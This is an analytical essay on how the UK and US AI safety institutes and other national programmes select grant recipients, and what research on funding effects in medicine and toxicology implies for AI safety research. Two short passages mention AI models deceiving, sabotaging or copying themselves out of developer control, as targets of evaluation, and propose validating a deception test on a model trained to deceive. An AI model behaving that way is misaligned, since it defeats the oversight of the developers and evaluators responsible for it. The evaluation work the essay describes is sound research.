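UK AISI gave outsiders a larger role in its first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, announced in 2024 before the institute changed its name. These grants, of up to £200,000 each, paid for the 20 projects on risks to society's wider systems. According to UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, EPSRC and Innovate UK, another public funder, ran the review on the institute's behalf. People from outside both UK AISI and the research councils assessed every application at the first stage. UK AISI also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist by lottery. A partial lottery limits the influence of reviewers' tastes when many good proposals are close in quality.

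UK AISI still had the final say, and chose projects in line with an expert panel's recommendations and its own objectives. But an official could not simply exclude a topic while sorting the first batch of forms, as a sponsor could in the Alignment Project.

The older scheme was also better on publication. Unless UK Research and Innovation agreed otherwise in writing, researchers had to make every reasonable effort to bring their findings to the public and release any software under an open-source licence. A duty to publish helps researchers who are under pressure to withhold findings, because they can point to the contract instead of arguing for a right to publish.

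The project's weak point was renewal. UK AISI planned a second phase of larger grants, and one of the main signs of success in the first phase was finding promising directions for the second. A team whose research had reached a dead end therefore had some reason to describe it as promising.

UK AISI shortlisted the Challenge Fund applications itself. According to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, it changed the terms three months after the launch, when it had received more than a hundred applications. Grantees would originally have been paid nothing until they finished. After potential applicants complained, UK AISI switched to monthly payments, which it expected to help smaller organisations most. It also revised the fund's priority topics to match its own research agenda more closely. This made UK AISI's interests clearer to applicants, but also gave them more reason to propose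 work that fit those interests.

Moving from outside to in-house review probably saved time. The Alignment Project planned to make final decisions within ten weeks of the closing date, which would be difficult with several outside reviewers for each of 800 applications. As a compromise, it could send outside reviewers a random sample of the applications that sponsors had rejected. If the reviewers would have shortlisted many of them, the sponsors' judgement would need further scrutiny.

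### The missing second round and the founding of Resolution

When UK AISI announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it promised to open applications for another round that summer, and it repeated this on the page about research priorities. Without giving a reason, it later said on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to run other grant schemes for academics.

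The plan may have changed because the people who ran the fund left. In 2026 Irving and other members of the alignment team founded Resolution, a non-profit based mainly in Berkeley, California, with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies pure mathematics to alignment. Another founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led the fund's strategy and operations, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Any scheme that lost both its scientific and operational leads would find it hard to run another round on time. But neither UK AISI nor Resolution has linked the departures to the change of plan, and a shortage of money or a shift in priorities would explain it equally well.

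Resolution wants to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, several times the size of the Alignment Project, and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders considered joining an AI company but said they stayed independent partly because they might need to warn the public that alignment is harder than people hope, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also thought that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. The founding post does not compare Resolution's freedom with the freedom its founders had in government. On its podcast, the careers charity 80,000 Hours described Irving's earlier job as advising government, and Irving replied that it had meant being part of the government.

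Resolution's independence from the companies will also have limits. It expects to need their most advanced models to automate its research, and acknowledges that the companies may refuse to share these without strong security. It plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm. This default is clearer than the Alignment Project's case-by-case rule, although an organisation can keep such a promise more easily when it publishes its own work than when it funds other people's.

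The post does not set out the terms on which the founders left UK AISI. Those terms matter because members of the alignment team had read more than 800 confidential research proposals, and some of the applicants may now compete with Resolution for staff and donations. Resolution's planned topics also overlap with the fund's agenda and include scalable oversight, debate and Scientist AI. Such overlap is expected when researchers continue their own line of work, and nothing in the public documents suggests that they misused a proposal. Britain's rules on outside appointments allow the government to set conditions when officials leave, so publishing any conditions would be a simple way to reassure applicants. The question may come up again, because Resolution is considering making grants of its own.

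Without a second round to apply for, the teams that hold the 60 grants have less reason to soften awkward results to please the funder. But UK AISI still expects to fund academics, and teams that hope to be among them may be more cautious because they do not know which topics the next scheme will favour.

The institute is not short of money. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the government allocated it £120 million in October 2026 for testing, research and technical standards, but mentions no new UK AISI grant scheme. The same plan includes a state laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI will contribute computing and access to its models worth £100 million, and Anthropic will contribute similar support worth up to £100 million. OpenAI's share is about 18 times what it gave the Alignment Project. Because the laboratory will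 rely on two developers for its tools, it will need firmer rules on selection and publication than the Alignment Project had, particularly if it studies whether those developers' models could help someone make a biological weapon.

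## Public records on other national programmes and on shifts in priorities

The dispute over how the US institute would choose outside researchers began before it had funded any. In December 2023, six weeks after the White House ordered the institute's creation, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of NIST. They wanted NIST to award research money openly, hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other federally funded scientists, and brief them on the process, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023).

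The lawmakers had a low opinion of the field that NIST was about to fund. They called its findings "often self-referential" and thought they were not revised enough after expert criticism. Researchers also disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. The lawmakers warned that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, so NIST should not hurry.

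They were also worried about procedure. According to a committee spokesperson in the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff told committee aides on 2 November that the agency intended to give grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public listening session or in a briefing for congressional staff. Two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, identified one of the groups as RAND, a long-established think tank. The committee would not confirm this. NIST said it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions.

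RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics objected that Open Philanthropy and some of RAND's leaders belonged to effective altruism, a movement that in their view exaggerates catastrophic risks from AI. Senior RAND staff had also contributed heavily to the executive order that set up the institute. A grant would therefore have paid RAND to study a problem that its own staff had helped put on the government's agenda. That is a good reason to hold an open competition, but it does not show that RAND's research was wrong. One of the two people who named RAND worked for a company that the research might have inconvenienced.

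The letter was not an attack on the institute itself, since two months later three of its six signatories joined a request for $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

### What NIST funded afterwards

The largest award for testing AI that followed was $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University. HigherGov's public record of the award, *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, gives the dates, the sum and a summary of the work. NIST made the award for two years from October 2024 through its general grant call, which also covers subjects such as fire research and neutron science. Any organisation outside the federal government could apply.

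This met the lawmakers' demand for public notice but only partly met their demand for competition. NIST considers applications to this call as they arrive, so it need not compare rival proposals. The record also does not list the reviewers or the number of applicants.

The subject matter matches the lawmakers' letter more closely. Carnegie Mellon promised a taxonomy of threats to language models and richer definitions of alignment, and the lawmakers had complained about disagreement over such taxonomies and definitions. NIST may have been responding to the letter, or it may simply have funded the kind of measurement research it has always preferred.

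Later deals looked more like purchases. In October 2025 US CAISI chose a contractor, Signature Science, to develop tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology (Signature Science, 2025). The agreement sets terms for future orders worth up to $3 million, so the company may receive less. NIST has also asked potential suppliers about tests for deception, sabotage and models copying themselves out of a developer's control. According to its notice, NIST might hold a competition for that work.

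None of these records names RAND as a recipient. A smaller or unannounced arrangement is still possible.

Most of NIST's AI funding is outside US CAISI, so the institute's awards alone give an incomplete picture of American priorities. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) put NIST's latest annual budget for AI research and measurement at $55 million, including $10 million for US CAISI. NIST announced that it had separately given the non-profit MITRE $20 million, twice US CAISI's annual budget, for two centres on AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

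### How Canada, the EU and others choose researchers

Other governments divide selection decisions differently. The table compares the American grants with Canada's programme and two EU arrangements, one for buying research and one for expert advice.

| Programme | Who selects | What the public can see | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST grants | NIST, after review | Recipient, sum, dates and summary | Recipients must disclose potential conflicts to the agency |
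| Canadian grants through CIFAR | CIFAR | Project titles and lead researchers | CIFAR's own policy |
| EU AI Office tenders | A committee of the European Commission | Winner and value of the contract | EU financial rules exclude officials with a conflict and allow the Commission to reject bidders with one |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission, after an open call | Members' declarations of interests | Members must be independent of AI developers |

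In Canada, the industry department funds researchers through CIFAR, so an official who dislikes a proposal cannot reject it directly. The department still decides how much money CIFAR gets and for what broad purpose, which lets it influence the whole programme more easily than any single project.

The EU AI Office controls which questions are studied much more tightly. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided into lots on subjects that included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Bidders could propose a method but not a different risk. This is reasonable for an office that needs evidence to enforce a law, but it would be a poor way to discover a risk the office had not thought of.

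The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model, which may lead the Commission to investigate. The panel does not award research money. Its conflict rules are stricter than any that UK AISI has published for the Alignment Project's advisers. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems, so a director of OpenAI could not serve. This requirement reduces the number of eligible people with inside knowledge of the newest models.

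India began funding outside work before it had an institute. In 2024 its national AI programme, IndiaAI, chose eight projects on themes set by the government, including reducing bias and auditing algorithms, and published the names of the host institutions. Singapore designated an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. The researchers who receive state money there are also the institute's staff, so a contract between the institute and a grant-holder does not separate the two.

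Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside existing public technology bodies, which do much of the work themselves. UK AISI's selection rules apply to what the Australian and Canadian institutes give the Alignment Project.

### What changed when Britain renamed its institute

Outsiders can also find evidence by comparing an institute's documents from before and after a change of government or minister. In the better-documented British case, Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, announced the institute's new name at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025 and explained it ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee.

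Kyle (2025) gave three main reasons for adopting the word "security". It better described the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AI systems had become markedly more capable in areas relevant to national security over the previous 18 months. The change also matched what the public expected of such a body, though Kyle cited no survey.

In the letter, Kyle directly instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly, and to set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Both instructions are good evidence that a minister changed the institute's agenda, because the minister signed them.

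Bias is a less clear case. Kyle left it to other schemes in the same department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which paid for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. Researchers could therefore still seek public money to study bias, but without a connection to the institute that tests unreleased models. Some kinds of bias may be hard to study without access to those models.

The emphasis on dangerous capabilities predates the new name. In October 2024, four months before the change, the institute awarded a £2.3 million contract to run a fund that would buy outside tests of what the most advanced models could do. The contract notice (Contracts Finder, 2025) describes a plan to "massively increase" the number of such tests. Its publication date is October 2025, about six months after the contract ended. An earlier version may have existed, but a notice published this late is of little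 use to anyone who wants to question a programme while it is running.

Two British calls for proposals, the Systemic Safety Grants of 2024 and the Alignment Project of 2025, are hard to compare because they had different purposes. A count of their topics would show a large shift from society to technology, but much of it would reflect that difference. The Challenge Fund, which opened the month after the renaming, still accepted work on society's resilience to AI.

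### What changed in the American texts

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the US institute but kept the institute. His new order called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March the institute's outside partners received a revised agreement. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED report republished by EMEA Tribune, compared it with the old one.

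NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It also dropped work on tracing the origin of digital content and labelling content made by AI. It replaced these with a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". One working group was to develop testing tools that would expand America's position in AI worldwide.

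These partners belonged to a consortium of companies, universities and charities that contribute expertise under cooperative research agreements. The agreements bring them no federal money, and most of the partners were not grant-holders. The revision therefore shows what the institute wanted from its collaborators, but gives little direct evidence of what it funded.

NIST's general grant call is better evidence about funding because editions are available from before and after the change of president. *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2024) included "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in its description of NIST's mission. The May 2025 edition omits that phrase and a specific mention of historically Black colleges. Both editions put innovation and industrial competitiveness at the centre of the mission.

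In a smaller change, the 2025 call omits greenhouse gas measurements, which were among the goals attached to the Carnegie Mellon award in October 2024. The two lists of goals are otherwise almost identical.

The AI topics seem to have changed less. According to an extract on the grant-listing site Granted AI, the 2025 call still invited research on trade-offs between qualities of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness. The call thus appears to keep two of the words that NIST had removed from the partner agreement two months earlier. Officials may have protected the topics or just reused an old paragraph. The awards made under the call would be more informative than its wording.

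The renaming followed in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the institute industry's contact in government, its present role, but left it inside NIST. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The later switch to "super intelligence" is even weaker evidence about research priorities because, as Terrill reports, the whole federal government adopted the term.

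In 2026 NIST also removed the word "Safety" from the consortium's name. Its six new task groups still include one on risks and impacts, one on chemical and biological security, and one on the "bias and limitations" of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. "Bias" could mean discrimination, political slant or statistical error, so the name alone does not show whether the old subject has returned. NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders cannot check what its roughly 280 members did before the change. NIST admits applicants with relevant skills in the order they apply, which leaves it little room for favouritism but does not ensure a balance of interests.

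### The bill to put US CAISI into law

US CAISI exists because successive administrations chose to keep it. H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would establish it in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

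The bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, twice the present budget, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the White House's science adviser agreed in July that the institute could use more money, partly to recruit experts who earn more in industry.

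Obernolte and Valerie Foushee, a co-sponsor, both signed the 2023 letter about openness in outside awards, but their draft of 16 June 2026 has no rules of its own for choosing outside researchers or disclosing awards. It would leave both to general federal law. The draft would require an annual report to Congress on the institute's budget and priorities, which would at least make later changes easier to trace.

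The draft would let the director decide whether to publish the institute's evaluations of AI models. Information from a company would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate the related activity. Companies are more likely to share sensitive details under these terms. But a director who wanted to avoid a dispute could publish the reassuring evaluations and withhold the alarming ones, like the sponsor in the electricity grid example.

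In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, adds that the institute had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

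The halt was not complete, as NIST has since released for public comment the institute's draft guidance on measuring uplift. But guidance on how to test models is much less awkward for a company than a report that its own model failed, and the questions from Congress were about reports on particular systems.

### Why timing does not prove that politics caused a change

Suppose the US institute now pays for less research on fairness than it did in 2024. Several things that happened at about the same time could explain the drop, the most obvious being the change of president.

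In February, Fortune (2025) reported expected job cuts at NIST that critics thought would severely reduce the government's ability to study AI risks. A smaller institute might drop subjects simply because it had nobody to supervise them. The cuts were political too, but a general staff cut differs from an instruction to avoid the subject of fairness.

Less than two weeks before the June renaming, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) also urged the Commerce Department to give the institute a larger role in assessing Chinese AI. The institute's duties now include evaluating the systems of foreign adversaries, and NIST lists an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, among its recent work. The administration may have wanted this change anyway, so the timing does not show how much pressure from Congress contributed.

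The technology also changed. An institute under no political pressure might move staff from research on bias to research on cyberattacks once models became good at hacking.

Official wording can also overstate or understate a change in priorities. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a non-profit that worked with the US institute, thought that the March changes came more or less directly from the White House and that the institute had to rewrite its plan to survive. If so, staff may have changed the vocabulary to protect the research, and the documents would exaggerate the shift. WIRED reported that it was unclear whether the White House had been involved or whether the new wording would affect most researchers' work. Documents can also miss a shift, because a team that expects a subject to become unwelcome may drop it before any official text changes.

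Comparing an institute with another funder would help separate the effect of a renaming from a wider trend. As an invented example, suppose that projects on bias fell from 20% to 8% of an institute's grants after it was renamed, and from 18% to 12% at a funder whose instructions had not changed. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, 6 of the institute's 12 percentage points reflect a wider decline, and the renaming could account for the other 6. With 50 grants in each period, those 6 points are only three projects, which could easily be chance. Real numbers of grants are about this small. The next section covers studies of larger funding programmes, which can measure such effects with more confidence.

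The Carnegie Mellon award allows a more modest check. NIST signed it under President Biden, and its two-year term included both the revised partner agreement and the June renaming. One of the three streams in the original plan covered accountability, transparency, fairness and explainability. Anyone could compare that plan with the papers the centre has published. If work on fairness had declined after March 2025 while the other streams continued, the next step would be to ask the researchers why, since the reason might only be that a key member of the team had left.

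## Statistical studies of how funding affects topics and findings

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal funder of medical research, to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to switch to a new subject.

### The cost of changing a scientist's subject

NIH funds research mainly through open competitions, in which scientists can propose almost anything related to health, and targeted calls, which set objectives and reserve money for them, much as an AI institute's calls do. According to the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, some targeted calls start with members of Congress who want research on a particular disease, and others with NIH staff who notice a gap in what the agency funds. Staff tend to dilute the political requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research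 on the virus, but the call for a Zika vaccine also covered many other viruses and bacteria.

Myers used software to score how closely the text of each call resembled each scientist's earlier papers. Myers then modeled the decision to apply as economists model a firm's decision to enter a market. The modeled decision depends on how close the call is to the scientist's past work, how much money it offers and how many rivals it is likely to attract. Leaving out rivals would make scientists seem less interested in money than they are, because large sums also draw more competitors.

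By this estimate, moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation of similarity requires roughly quadrupling the expected funding. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could do this by doubling both. An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

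A move of one standard deviation is modest. Myers describes a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The virologist would prefer the average project only if its expected funding were roughly four times that of the close one.

NIH does not choose the subjects of its calls at random, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Staff who fill gaps pick subjects that scientists tend to avoid, while the diseases Congress favours tend to offer good scientific opportunities. Myers (2023) reports in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science* that the calls did not appear to target fashionable topics, which removes one concern.

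UK AISI's grants run from £50,000 to £1 million. The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000, or £225,000 a year over two years. Even the largest grant, spread over two years, would fall short of Myers's extra $1 million (about £750,000) a year. Applicants had about a one in 13 chance of winning, so their average expected funding was £34,000. If AI researchers are anything like NIH's scientists, grants of this size will rarely turn an established researcher towards a distant subject, and will mostly go to people who already wanted to work on something close to the institute's priorities. The institute would then influence topics mainly through how it sorts applications, which decides which of those people can hire staff and carry on.

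It may take less money to get AI researchers to change topics, though. Single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, whereas someone who studies downloadable AI models can often switch topics without buying anything except computing time. Students and newcomers from other fields have less specialised work to abandon, and Myers's method is of little use for studying them because it relies on earlier papers. But AI researchers, like biomedical scientists, also have preferences and hard-won knowledge that make switching harder.

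Scientists who won targeted grants tended to stay with the new direction, so a single round of funding could influence a field for years after the institute changes its priorities. Targeted grants were also larger and easier to win than open ones, which makes them an expensive way to fund research. Myers thinks the scientists who pursue them may be productive enough to more than offset the extra cost.

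### What happens when private money replaces public money

A government can also change research by cutting funding. Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They compared researchers in narrow fields where total federal funding had temporarily dropped by at least 40% with researchers in fields without such cuts. The comparison allowed for whatever else was happening in each university department that year. Before the cuts, the two groups' results had followed parallel trends.

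The affected researchers lost 14% of their total funding. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, which limited the loss. Publications fell by about 15%, and the missing papers were more often the kind of basic research that other scientists cite heavily. Researchers became about 80% less likely to found a high-tech company. Patenting roughly doubled, but the extra patents were of lower quality.

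A shortage of money alone should have reduced patents too. Babina and colleagues think the best explanation is the terms attached to the money. Companies usually claim broad rights over results they pay for, while federal grants mostly leave researchers free to publish or start a business. More than 40% of the patents that ended up with private firms went to the firm that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% if firms and patents had been matched at random. However, the researchers also had less money overall, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the change in funding source. Its publication data also come from PubMed, a medical database, so the 15% figure may not apply to computer science.

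In this study, "federal funding" means grants with very few conditions. Some commissioned research on AI has more, such as the EU's ownership of results under its standard contracts and the Alignment Project's case-by-case limits on publication. In these respects such awards resemble company money, so they may not produce the openness Babina and colleagues found, even though a government pays. Their results also suggest that if an institute dropped a subject such as bias, some researchers might continue with company money, but the company might then own their findings.

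### The funding effect in drug trials

None of this concerns whether funders influence findings. The richest evidence on that question comes from medicine, where researchers have compared industry-funded trials with others for about 25 years. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare who paid, and that trials within one area are often similar enough to pool.

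Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had any other sponsor. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published their review as *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

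The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer using the usual checklist would therefore have missed the effect of sponsorship. An AI institute that relies on peer review of finished papers could miss a similar effect.

### How a funding effect arises without fraud

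A company can get more favourable results than other funders without anyone faking data. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* reports several explanations, the most innocent being that companies pay for trials of drugs they already think are better. In that case, the favourable results reflect the companies' good judgement about drugs, and the trials may be sound.

Other explanations are more troubling. A trial can compare a new drug with too low a dose of a rival. In most of the unequal comparisons that one group of researchers examined, the sponsor's drug had the higher dose. A sponsor can also choose the outcome on which its product is likely to do well, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Authors can also describe a mediocre result generously. Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others,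 though only six papers had looked at this.

Research on statins, which lower cholesterol, helps show whether sponsored studies favour a product because it is good or because of how it is compared. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* found that every company-sponsored study reported the sponsor's own statin to be good value, even against competing statins. Two rival drugs cannot each be better value than the other for the same patients at the same prices, so much of the pattern probably comes from how the studies set up the comparison.

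The same choices exist in AI research. Suppose a developer helps pay for a comparison of safeguards against misuse. The team could bias the comparison while reporting only correct numbers. It could run a competitor's model on its default settings and the developer's model on its strictest ones, which is the equivalent of an unequal dose. Or it could count only refusals of openly harmful requests, even though the DualChem results suggest that ambiguous requests are the harder problem.

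Adding public money may weaken the link between industry funding and favourable results without removing it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials with only industry money and 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. This is mildly encouraging for pooled funds such as the Alignment Project. But trials with mixed funding may study different questions from those a company pays for alone, and the comparison included no trials without industry money.

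### Passive smoking and bisphenol A

The largest funding effects come from disputes in which an industry could have lost its whole market. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it. Authors with links to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful.

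Barnes and Bero estimated an odds ratio of 88.4 between industry links and finding no harm, after adjusting for the reviews' quality, peer review, topic and year. If 10% of other authors had found no harm, this would imply that about 91% of linked authors did, making them about nine times as likely to find none, not 88 times. The sample was small, so the confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the lower end would imply about 65% of linked authors.

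The reviews all covered the same literature, so the tobacco industry could not have produced the gap by paying for different experiments. It could have done so by hiring people who already doubted the harm. Barnes and Bero counted an author as linked if the author was known to have taken the industry's money or joined its sponsored activities, so their data do not show whether the opinion or the money came first. Although this makes little difference to readers, who see a skewed set of published opinions either way, it matters a good deal to a funder designing safeguards. A guaranteed right to publish would protect an author under pressure but would do nothing about a sponsor that picks authors for their views.

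Bisphenol A, a chemical in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, imitates the hormone oestrogen. vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A*, counted 115 animal studies of low doses, of which 94 reported significant effects. More than 90% of the government-funded studies found effects and none of the industry-funded ones did. An update by vom Saal and Welshons (2006), in *Large effects from small exposures*, gives the full numbers:

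| Funder | Found harm | Found no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 109 | 10 | 119 |
| Chemical companies | 0 | 11 | 11 |

If the funder had no effect on the outcome, the odds against all 11 company studies being among the 21 that found no harm would be more than a billion to one. The pattern is almost certainly not due to chance, but it could reflect other differences between the two groups of studies.

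One difference was that several studies that found no harm used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen and so would be unlikely to respond to bisphenol A. Most of the government-funded studies that found no harm used the same strain or looked for effects in the uterus that, according to vom Saal and Welshons, bisphenol A does not cause. The choice of test therefore largely predicts the result, whoever funds the study.

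The studies also differed in whether researchers could tell a safe chemical from a failed experiment. Researchers usually do this with a positive control, a group of animals given a substance known to have the effect. In two industry-funded studies, mice given a potent synthetic oestrogen looked no different from untreated mice. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program raised the possibility that something, perhaps their feed, had already exposed all the animals to oestrogen. The researchers in both studies nevertheless concluded that bisphenol A had no effect. A test for deception in AI systems can fail in the same way, and a simple check is to run it on a model deliberately trained to deceive. If the test finds no deception in that model, finding none in another model is only weak evidence that the other model isn't deceptive.

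Vom Saal and Welshons were parties to this dispute, which their own experiments had started. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* objected that regulators had declared the chemical safe mainly because of a few industry-funded studies that followed laboratory rules. Tyl, who had directed some of the criticised studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies* (2009) by distinguishing research that follows official testing guidelines from research that looks for new effects. Manufacturers typically pay for the first kind because regulators want it, while government grants often pay for the second, so part of the gap in the table may reflect the type of study rather than the funder. A later US government study, discussed in the case histories below, tried to settle the matter.

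### Why adjusting for differences can hide influence

A natural way to address such a dispute is to compare only similar studies, such as those that used the same strain of rat. Whether this is right depends on who chose the strain and why. If researchers chose it because of a guideline or their laboratory's habits, it is a confounder, a difference that would have existed without the sponsor's influence, and an analyst should adjust for it. If the sponsor chose it because it was insensitive, the choice of strain is how the sponsor influenced the result. Adjusting for it would then remove the funding effect from the statistical estimate even though the sponsor had influenced the research.

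A comparison of AI safety papers by funder or employer would have difficulty isolating the influence of either on the findings. Researchers at AI companies can test models that nobody else has, and they may study problems that their employers hope to fix. If their papers turned out to be more reassuring than those from universities, the reason could be the models, the problems or the employer's interests. Comparing only papers that used the same test on the same model would rule out the first two explanations, but it would also miss any effect of a company steering its staff towards an easy test.

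Missing disclosures make comparisons even harder, because a paper that names no funder may have had one. To address this, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a study of reviews about artificially sweetened drinks, repeated its analysis without the reviews that had disclosed no funding. In AI research, the same check should cover free computing and special access to models, which can be worth more to a team than a grant.

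### Government as the neutral baseline

All these studies of findings have a more basic limitation for a government AI institute. They test whether industry funding is associated with different results, and they put government funding in the comparison group, as if a government had no preferences.

The size of the estimates depends on that assumption. As an invented example, suppose that 50% of studies free of any influence would favour a product, and that 64% of industry-funded studies do. If government funders have no effect, the ratio of the industry rate to the government rate is 1.28. If government funding lowers the government rate to 45%, the ratio rises to 1.42, although the industry rate is unchanged. If it raises the government rate to 55%, the ratio falls to 1.16. The published comparisons cannot distinguish these cases.

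Different parts of a government can disagree about the same research. For bisphenol A, government grants paid for most of the research that reported harm, but the US Food and Drug Administration discounted much of it. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* identified eight animal studies that the agency had evaluated between 2009 and 2013. All eight reported harm, and the agency dismissed seven, citing problems such as unclear methods, too few doses and too few animals. Those may have been good reasons, but anyone who coded both the grants and the agency's reviews as neutral because they came from government would have missed a serious disagreement.

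It is also harder to say which result a government wants than which result a drug company wants, since the company wants its drug to work. An AI institute might welcome an alarming finding because it justifies the institute's budget, while the minister above it might prefer a reassuring one that helps to attract investment. If a study found no average difference between government-funded papers and others, the funding could have had no influence, or the two pressures could have cancelled out. Researchers would have to specify beforehand which result each part of government preferred on each subject, and have the papers classified by someone who does not know who funded them.

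### What data on AI grants would allow a comparable test

The hardest part of measuring how funding affects research is finding a fair comparison group. NIH's funding decisions can provide one. Its reviewers score each application, but the agency funds by rank, so of two applications with nearly the same score, one may lose because it faced stronger competition. In lecture slides, Myers describes how Azoulay and colleagues used these "windfalls" to measure what extra NIH funding produces. Researchers could use an AI institute's scores in a similar way, by comparing projects just above the cut-off with projects just below it.

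The Alignment Project funded 60 proposals and turned down 41 others it had shortlisted, so the two groups are small for a statistical comparison. If each proposal led to one paper, an analyst could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 28 percentage points between the groups. Detecting a gap as large as the one in drug trials, 50% versus 64%, would take about 200 papers in each group. To collect that many, several institutes would have to keep records in the same form and pool them over some years.

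Unfunded teams also have less money, and some never do the study. A second comparison, with shortlisted teams that found money from a research council or a charity, would help to separate the effect of having a grant from the effect of having this particular funder. For both comparisons, an outside analyst would need:

- The first application, the final proposal and the sponsor's comments in between, which would show who chose the test.
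- Reviewers' scores for winners and losers, and the cut-off.
- All sources of money, computing and model access, along with the authors' employers.
- The publication terms, any changes the funder requested, and whether the results appeared.

Applicants would not want rivals to read their rejected proposals, but an institute could let a university team study them on terms like those under which Babina and colleagues used confidential tax records. The US Census Bureau supervised that work and checked the results before release so that they would not identify anyone.

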